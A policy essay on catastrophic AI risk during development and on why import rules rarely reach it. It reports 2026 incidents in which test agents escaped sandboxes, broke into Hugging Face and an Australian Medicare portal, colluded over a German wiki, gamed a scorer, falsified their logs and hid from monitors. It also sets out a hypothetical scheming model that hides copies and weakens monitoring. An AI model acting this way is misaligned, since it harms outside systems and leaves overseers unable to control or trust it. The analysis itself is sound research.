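# Catastrophic AI risk that arises during development, and how far import rules reach it

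## How import rules work and when they begin to apply

An import rule sets conditions on products entering a country's market to protect the people who live there. Countries have such rules for cars, toys, medicines and food, and products that fail them may not be sold. Governments have recently begun to treat artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets conditions for AI systems and models on the Union market and applies to both European and foreign sellers.

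Some rules on AI aim to reduce catastrophic risk, which is the risk that an AI model causes mass casualties or very large damage because someone misuses it, it takes part in a cyberattack, or its developer loses control of it. Each law sets its own threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic. Most of the concern is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which can write text and software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The developer has a working model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can buy it, and some models never go on sale. How much an import rule reduces catastrophic risk therefore depends on where the danger arises and at what stage of the model's life.

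### The stages of a frontier model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose model into steps. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and alternate between refining and testing until it meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, content filters or tools for acting on a computer, and deploy the system for their own use or for customers. After deployment, they monitor and update it. These steps overlap in practice. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

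A coarser sequence is enough for a regulator. The developer trains and tests the model, uses it in-house, sells it in the home country and finally exports it. The home country is where the developer is based and where the authorities can inspect it, give it orders and penalise it directly. The development stage is everything before the model is first offered to outsiders.

During pre-training a model mostly processes data, and the danger comes from flaws or hidden sabotage that show only later. Testing carries a different danger because testers now give models tools and goals. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes the testing of AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps) as an active process in which the agent re-plans, retries and delegates work. Testers may also switch off some safeguards to see the behaviour those safeguards would suppress. They may then be running a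 model of unknown ability with fewer restraints than the version that will go on sale, and it can harm organisations that do not train, test or host it.

In-house use, or internal deployment, comes next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and predicts that the most advanced systems will be used this way first, some of them for their whole service life. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects company disclosures about how long this period lasts. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. For most of the recent models,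 outsiders do not know how long internal use lasted.

Delaney and colleagues trace the dangers of this period to two sources, a model that takes harmful actions on its own and an employee or contractor who abuses access to it. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, including the training of the next model, use the model's capabilities in a large attack, or copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's control. These harms are easier to cause inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

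Much of this argument is inferred from models' access and capabilities, because there is little public information about internal deployment. At least one developer accepts that internal models can be dangerous. In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The company also said that its responsibility begins with training and that it had delayed the pre-training of one recent model to strengthen safety, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same reporting. These are the company's own statements, and nobody outside it has verified the delay.

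Once a model is on sale at home, strangers can use it, and some will try to misuse it or remove its safeguards. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors also find its faults and publish them. Export brings more customers in more places, but it seldom adds a new kind of danger, because the same model is already on sale at home.

### Trigger, party and sanction

An import rule has a trigger, a party it binds and a sanction. The trigger is the event that makes the duty begin, usually when a product crosses the border or when a seller first offers it on the market, which the EU AI Act calls "placing on the market". The rule normally binds the manufacturer, the seller or the importer. The sanction is a fine or the loss of access to the market. A manufacturer with no staff or property in the importing country can ignore a fine more easily than the loss of its customers there, so much of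 an import rule's force comes from market leverage, the influence a country has over a foreign company because it can block the company's sales there.

Trade law ties import rules to products. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers technical regulations, which are documents that lay down mandatory "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". WTO members must treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic ones, which is one reason why an import rule usually takes the form of a general market rule that domestic sellers must obey too. A technical regulation may restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires, and the aims listed in the agreement include national security and human health and safety.

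The word "related" limits the production methods covered by that definition. *What is a “Technical Regulation” in the TBT Agreement?*, a legal article, traces the word to a proposal by Mexico, whose negotiators wanted to exclude production methods that have nothing to do with the product's characteristics. Governments were wary of rules on foreign production because a country can use them to shelter its own firms or impose its policies on others. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, later required a "sufficient nexus" between method and characteristics, but it has not settled how close the link must be.

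The EU banned the import and sale of seal products, largely because its public objected to the way hunters killed the animals. It made exceptions for hunts by Inuit and for hunts that manage marine resources. The WTO's case summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), records that the Appellate Body found that the regime did not lay down product characteristics, and that it did not rule on whether the regime laid down related production methods. Under the WTO's general agreement on trade in goods (GATT), the judges accepted the ban as necessary to protect public morals but faulted the way the EU applied the exceptions, which favoured seal products from Greenland over those from Canada and Norway.

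Two lessons from the seal case carry over to AI. The first is that an import rule can change conduct abroad. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban had lowered demand for seal products in the EU and worldwide, which reduced the number of seals killed inhumanely. But because the ban worked through demand, a hunter who never meant to sell to Europe had no reason to change anything.

The second is that production methods fit awkwardly into rules about products. If a country requires developers to remove instructions for making pathogens from their training data, that changes what the finished model can do, so the requirement is clearly linked to a product characteristic. If it requires developers to cut their test computers off from the internet, the link is faint, because the finished model may be identical whether or not an earlier version escaped during a test. The production conditions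 that would most reduce risk during development are therefore the hardest to treat as product rules. That alone does not make them unlawful, since GATT would still leave room to defend them, as it did for the purpose of the seal ban. The technical-barriers agreement also excludes services, and a model that customers reach over the internet may well count as one, in which case a separate WTO agreement applies.

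### The product and the harm can cross a border separately

An unsafe car endangers people where it is driven. A country that keeps such cars off its market protects its residents from them (visiting drivers aside), however many the manufacturer sells elsewhere. The same is true of asbestos and toys with toxic coatings. Checking these products at the border makes sense because they can't harm people in the country until they are brought in.

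Unlike a car, a chemical plant on a shared river can poison people in a downstream country to which it exports nothing, and no condition on imported chemicals would help them. Frontier models can resemble both. A customer who misuses a model in the importing country poses the familiar problem of a dangerous product, but an AI agent with an internet connection can act on computers in a country where nobody has bought it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, one of several such incidents that year. The agent's access did not depend on OpenAI having customers in Australia.

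Misuse can also harm people in countries where the model isn't on sale. Someone who steals a model's weights can launch an attack from anywhere, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread regardless of where the model was on sale.

### Four models and one import rule

Suppose a firm in country A builds four frontier models. Model 1 is still in training or testing. Model 2 is in use, but only inside the firm. Model 3 is on sale only in A. Model 4 is on sale in both A and country B. Country B has an import rule that requires the seller to show, before anyone offers a frontier model in B, that it has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. B can fine the seller or shut the model out. Model 2 has a real counterpart that happens to have the same name. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) concerns an internal model, apparently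 more powerful than Mythos, that Anthropic does not plan to release.

| Model | Where it is | One way it could harm people in B | Does B's import rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | In training or testing in A | It leaves its test environment and enters computers in B | No |
| Model 2 | In use inside the firm only | An insider steals its weights and sells them to an attacker | No |
| Model 3 | On sale in A only | A customer in A uses it to attack a hospital network in B | No |
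| Model 4 | On sale in A and B | A customer in B uses it to plan an attack | Yes, from the first offer in B |

All four models can harm people in B, but the rule applies only to Model 4, and it applies late. Model 4 was once at the stage Model 1 is at now, and then at Model 2's. Suppose the firm trained and tested it for three months, used it in-house for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and sold it in A for another two months. B's rule then began to apply six and a half months after training started. If the model broke into a computer in B in the second month, the rule did not yet apply to the firm.

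B could write the rule to cover how a model was developed. It could demand records of the training data and a log of every incident during testing, and refuse entry to a model with a bad history. Under the trade agreement on technical barriers, assessors may also work at the supplier's facilities abroad if a country's approval procedure provides for it. A firm that expects to sell in B would then have a reason to keep good records, and perhaps to test more carefully, from the first day of training. This is the best argument for using import rules against development risk, and it has some force, since a firm that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will usually want to sell in every large market it can.

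The argument holds only if the firm wants to sell that particular model in B, and it may never sell Models 1, 2 and 3 there. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back more of their best systems, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner when competitors cannot use it. Delaney and colleagues see the same incentive. A firm that keeps a model for its own use loses little if B closes its market. B could still prosecute a break-in under its own criminal law, if it could reach anyone to prosecute, but only after the damage had happened.

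Kwon and Casper see the same weakness in AI regulation generally. They say lawmakers borrowed three assumptions from product regulation: that development and deployment are separate in time, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties attach when a product enters the market. None of these holds for internal deployment. Duties can start sooner, as they do in other dangerous industries. Inspectors from the US nuclear regulator work on site at nuclear facilities, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants AI safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies submit test results at a "release gate" and that evaluators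 also be able to run tests during training. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act, though triggered by market entry, may cover some models that no company has released.

Whether a law or agreement reaches the development stage depends on when its duty begins, whom it binds and what it can stop. The duty under B's rule begins when a model is first offered in B. Under another instrument, it might begin when a training run starts or when a company first uses a model in-house. B's rule binds whoever sells Model 4 in B, which may be a local importer who has never seen the training logs, while the authorities in A can give orders to the developer. B can stop sales of Model 4 within its territory, but it cannot halt a training run in A or disconnect an agent there. A law in A might not do so either, if it only requires the developer to publish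 a safety plan.

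## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the four-model example, Model 1 leaves its test environment and enters computers in another country. Several AI companies disclosed real incidents of this kind during 2026. In each one, a company was running AI agents on its own computers, and some gained access to systems whose owners had no part in the work. Each running copy of a model counts as one agent, so a single test can involve thousands of them. OpenAI has published the most detail. Its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, filled a German website with messages to one another and entered an Australian government portal.

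### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, published the first public account of the intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. Its monitoring software had detected an intruder in its production systems earlier that week, and a log of more than 17,000 events pointed to a swarm of AI agents. Staff found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. They fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. They did not know whose agents these were or which model powered them.

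OpenAI was running its own agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no open route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its commercial products. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in shared software to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private code repositories.

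OpenAI was slow to connect the two events. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders took the shared software offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered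 an earlier response. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* focuses on this admission. Only OpenAI had the signals, so nobody outside the company could have acted on them.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had set up a shared message board. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt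 to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read unaided, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They did not check OpenAI's own report. Their work therefore gives some independent support for the number of agents and the course of the attack, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from the company itself.

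OpenAI's most important finding for import rules is that an internal-only research model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". One of the model's agents carried out the main chain of the break-in. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began the model's training runs in May and June and did not intend to release it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a small number of staff used it for research. OpenAI's first notice about the incident (2026, updated 28 July) describes the model as a prototype that the company had since deactivated and encrypted.

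This model combined features of Models 1 and 2 in the example. The intrusion happened during testing, and outside the tests only the developer's staff used the model. The developer never put it on the market at home or abroad.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data. GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like Model 4 because OpenAI sells it, but the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial version. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, an inspector who examined only the commercial version would have missed the more dangerous one.

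The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without safeguards, but the safeguards on commercial models slowed the company's investigation. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with those models, the providers' filters blocked their requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines instead.

### A German wiki as a message board

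OpenAI's agents had been using outside systems since May. One was DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, which the agents had permission to read but not to post on. They used it to store results, pass answers to one another and share tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Four security researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their findings on 4 September. They counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages.

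Willison, a software developer who summarised the findings on his weblog, writes that a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. By his account, activity then surged from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. Some agents made backup copies of pages after others had spotted the deletions. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

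It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean somebody there knew in June, but the run may simply have ended. Satter reported for Reuters on 5 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI acknowledged the incident that day, after the researchers had published their work and Reuters had reported on it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents and that outsiders found them. The moderator had seen the posts in June, but nothing suggests the moderator knew where they came from.

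The agents were in development, but the exact stage is less certain. Satter describes cheating "during tests", and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes agents trading answers on a timed test. Such a test could be a separate evaluation or a graded exercise within a training run. OpenAI's August account mentions training runs in which agents that should have worked alone left notes for one another on outside services. Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission has said publicly whether the models on the wiki were ever released.

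Volunteers have since traced what looks like agent activity on other websites, though much of it is unconfirmed. On an abandoned site, such activity can go on for weeks before anyone questions it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, during an internal test, OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on health in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list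 of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The portal holds aggregate statistics, some of which are not public. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the system had repeatedly denied the agent access and that the agent kept looking for another way in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting.

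The breach occurred during the evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. This is the clearest case of Model 1 harming another country, because the model was being tested inside the company and the damaged system belonged to a foreign government.

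OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs begun after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff read the email the next day and began to check the claim on 14 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

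OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October. Chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

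### Similar incidents at other developers

Anthropic told the same committee that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. It did disclose on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Bzh.life, a weak source for a case this important, reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The outlet calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April.

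| Incident | Model | Stage | Systems entered | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal-only research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | Testing | Hugging Face and accounts at other services | Agents sought to pass a test, some of it impossible |
| German wiki, May to July | OpenAI agents, model not public | Testing or training | DseWiki | Misalignment, according to OpenAI |
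| Medicare portal, June | Unreleased OpenAI model | Testing | Medicare statistics portal | The model took unintended actions while looking up answers |
| Anthropic, from April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Testing | Three organisations | Misconfigured tests |
| Google, May | Gemini | Testing | Three companies | The model left its test environment on its own |

The Brussels Times also reports that the Chinese company Alibaba has faced similar incidents. The table probably overstates the share of harm that occurs in testing, because developers keep detailed logs of their own tests and have been searching them since July, with OpenAI reviewing runs back to November 2025. Nobody has searched customers' use of these models in the same way for this table, and customers' misuse would appear in other records. The cases show that a model can harm outsiders before it goes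 on sale, but not what share of all harm arises at that stage.

### Operational failures, misalignment and the size of the harm

One reading is that these breaches were operational failures: staff made mistakes in setting up the tests, the models did what capable software does in a badly sealed environment, and better isolation would solve most of the problem. Anthropic's cases fit this reading best, since the tests were misconfigured. Parts of the OpenAI record fit it too. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the public internet. Staff saw warnings and let the tests go on. Kwon told the Australian committee that the breaches there were accidental and "not super sophisticated".

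The Hugging Face records also contain evidence that better isolation would not have been enough, because it would not remove habits that a model acquired in training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI classes the behaviour as misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the testers intended, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

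Both readings are partly right, and the balance differs from case to case. The dispute matters for the remedy because an inspector worried about operational failure would check sandboxes, alarms and the authority of on-call staff, while one worried about misalignment would also want to see what the training rewarded. It matters much less for import rules, because the fault arose on the developer's premises before any sale, whether it lay in the sandbox or in the model.

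None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. Hugging Face lost limited internal data and several credentials, the Medicare agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, and TNW found no measurable harm from the wiki case. A sceptic can fairly object that a company that accidentally defaces an old wiki is far from causing mass casualties.

The speed of the Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence on the other side. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code on one small part of its systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The same access to a hospital network could be far more serious. But these agents were looking for test answers and information about a scorer, and Hugging Face detected them within days. These cases don't show whether such a group would succeed against a better-defended target, or what it would do there. Chloé Touzet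 of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, said "We got lucky this time", and she may be right, but the incident gives no way to measure how much luck was involved.

### What the affected countries could do

Before the breaches, the affected countries could do very little. Australia did not know that OpenAI was running a test that might touch its websites, and it had no dedicated AI safety law under which it could ask. Its only protection was the portal's security. The moderator of the German wiki deleted pages but had no reason to connect the test with OpenAI, and so could not tell its researchers to stop it. Hugging Face was better placed because it had good monitoring and specialists to call on, but it could only remove the agents from its own network. The test continued until OpenAI stopped it.

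Australia had more options after the event. It set up a taskforce to investigate, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but such laws usually depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI maintains that it did not intend its models' actions.

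Parliament obtained an apology, documents and promises from OpenAI. The company sent a senior executive to Sydney and promised to set up a local taskforce, although no Australian law on AI obliged it to. Part of the reason must be commercial, because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia and had public trust to repair. This informal market leverage worked even though the model at fault was never for sale, but it was limited. Altman stayed away, and the Australian government had reason not to push too hard because it hopes to attract investment from American AI companies.

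The European Union's AI Act might apply to these incidents. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. He did not say when it arrived, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. No one has explained which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. Andrš asks whether the Act covers an internal model at all, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, after all three OpenAI incidents.

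Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion "from a corporate blog". The wiki report improved on that, but it still came from the company after the event. In the United States, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, as Fortune reported, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

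No ordinary import rule clearly applied to any of the three OpenAI cases. If Australia had adopted Country B's rule from the four-model example, it would have covered the OpenAI models that Australians can use, but not the unreleased model behind the Medicare breach. In the Hugging Face case, the same rule might have given a regulator a reason to ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI sells that model and its agents took part. The regulator could then have seen that model's test record, but the rule would not have covered the internal-only model that did most of the damage.

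A country could instead require any developer that sells even one model there to report unauthorised access by any of its agents, including those in testing. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a reporting duty. Like an import rule, such a duty would have little force against a developer that sells nothing in the country.

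Developers also can't report a breach until they notice it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, and it had not recorded the incident until about day 55. A strict reporting law could have removed most of the remaining 29 days, but it could have shortened the first 55 only if it also required the company to watch its agents more closely. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Another hack had affected New South Wales the week before the hearing, and OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours.

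## Models kept inside the company: automated AI research and GPT-6.1 Astra

The 2026 break-ins happened during tests and training. Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model for its own work, can last much longer and can give the model a role in the company's research.

### Why a developer may keep its strongest model

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in April 2025, give two commercial reasons for keeping a model in-house. First, researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that could do their jobs might turn a staff of hundreds into the equivalent of tens of millions, so using it could be worth far more than selling access to it. Second, keeping the model in-house denies competitors the same help, which matters more if the first company whose AI matches human abilities across the board wins most of the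 market.

Companies may also keep a model internal out of caution. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and held it back until early 2024 while it used the prototype for safety research. Safe Superintelligence plans a single product, a safe AI system that far exceeds human abilities, so it will probably never sell any weaker models it builds along the way.

Developers also have a financial reason to release their best models, since they need revenue to pay for training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has "ever broadly deployed". The word "broadly" means OpenAI could have a stronger model in-house, but the launch suggests that leading companies are still selling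 their best models.

### What changes when only the developer uses a model

Kwon and Casper compare public and in-house use point by point. This table condenses their comparison.

| | Public use | In-house use |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters and usage limits | Often fewer, and some versions comply with any request |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface | Some staff can change the model's standing instructions and connect it to other models |
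| Tasks | Work for customers, with little access to the developer's own systems | Company code, private data, experiments and training runs |
| Changes | Separate versions, which customers want to stay stable | Frequent retraining and many variants |
| Outside observers | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors | None, unless the company or an employee discloses something |

A model receives its standing instructions before every request, so anyone who can edit them can change how it behaves for all its users. Stix and colleagues give an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At one point the instructions for its Grok 3 model included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this. Grok 3 was a public product and the press reported the change, but a similar edit to an internal model might never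 become public.

Frequent retraining can also make an assessment out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change seemed big enough to require a new assessment. Public models change too, but each new version is an obvious time to test them again.

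Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about the tools and permissions that internal models have. Companies can tighten the rules for in-house use. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

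### AI research that outpaces human checking

Stix and colleagues describe two main ways in which internal deployment could end in catastrophe. In the first, a company uses its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one. At first, engineers review everything. As the model produces more, their review becomes the slowest part of the work, and the company lets the model add code to its systems directly. Once a better model is ready, the company gives it the research job, and it helps build its own successor. The company has less and less time to test each generation before the next one replaces it. Its staff could come to rely on models whose abilities and behaviour they do not understand.

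Stix and colleagues illustrate this with rough numbers for algorithmic efficiency, which improves when developers can reach the same performance with less computation. They assume that efficiency currently triples each year, and suppose that AI research done by AI would raise the yearly gain to ninefold. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company would then make a normal year's progress in six months.

In this example, the pace of research doubles, although the yearly efficiency gain triples. Gains compound, and 9 is 3 squared, so a ninefold improvement equals two years of progress at the usual threefold rate. Tripling the pace would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year and fit a normal year's progress into four months. The figure to look for in company data is therefore a sustained doubling of pace. The calculation holds the faster pace constant, whereas Stix and colleagues expect each new model to speed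 up the work again.

Nothing in this path so far requires a model with harmful goals, but the danger grows if one of the models is scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In their illustration, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and the company gives it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and disagreements among staff then slow it down. Each time the model gets around one of these, its results improve, which reinforces the behavior. It might then hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring software and sabotage safety research. By the time anyone noticed, copies could be running throughout the company and its partners and could carry out large cyberattacks in other countries.

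That scenario is hypothetical, and it requires the model to acquire such goals, conceal them during testing and be capable enough to act on them. When the report came out, researchers had seen leading models scheme only clumsily, and only in controlled experiments.

Evidence from 2026 makes some of the steps more plausible. The Hugging Face case showed that training can reinforce habits the developer does not want. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI added that the model still appears to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. If that is right, people can still catch a model making elaborate plans, but with less margin for error than before.

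### How much AI research is already automated

The public figures come from the companies, and the share of code that AI writes is the easiest to misread. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Kwon and Casper cite his later statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code merged into its systems in May. This is lower than the figure Amodei gave, perhaps because the two statements count different things. The share of code is also a weak guide to the speed of research, because a company can produce far more code and still wait weeks for the experiments that show whether an idea works.

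Anthropic published a more direct measure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, at a level Anthropic labels AL4, so the figure could exaggerate Claude's independence. It also understates Claude's involvement, because it leaves out work in which Claude only assists. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an outside rater might have drawn the line elsewhere. Even if the ratings are rough, the rise is steep for six months. Some of the work may use Claude models that customers can also buy, so the 26% measures automation and not how much Anthropic keeps to itself.

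Kwon and Casper record that Altman wanted OpenAI to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks completed by OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention. This casts some doubt on whether the system meets OpenAI's definition, which involves tasks several times longer.

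Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling of pace, which is the speed-up in Stix and colleagues' example. This is compatible with the 26%, because a model could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace if it takes the easier tasks, or if its experiments still have to wait for computing power and for people to decide what to try next. The figures don't show that research has already outpaced human checking at either company, but they do show that the companies are handing over research work quickly, which is how the first threat path begins. An inspector who examined only the finished product would not see this handover.

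### Power that outsiders cannot see

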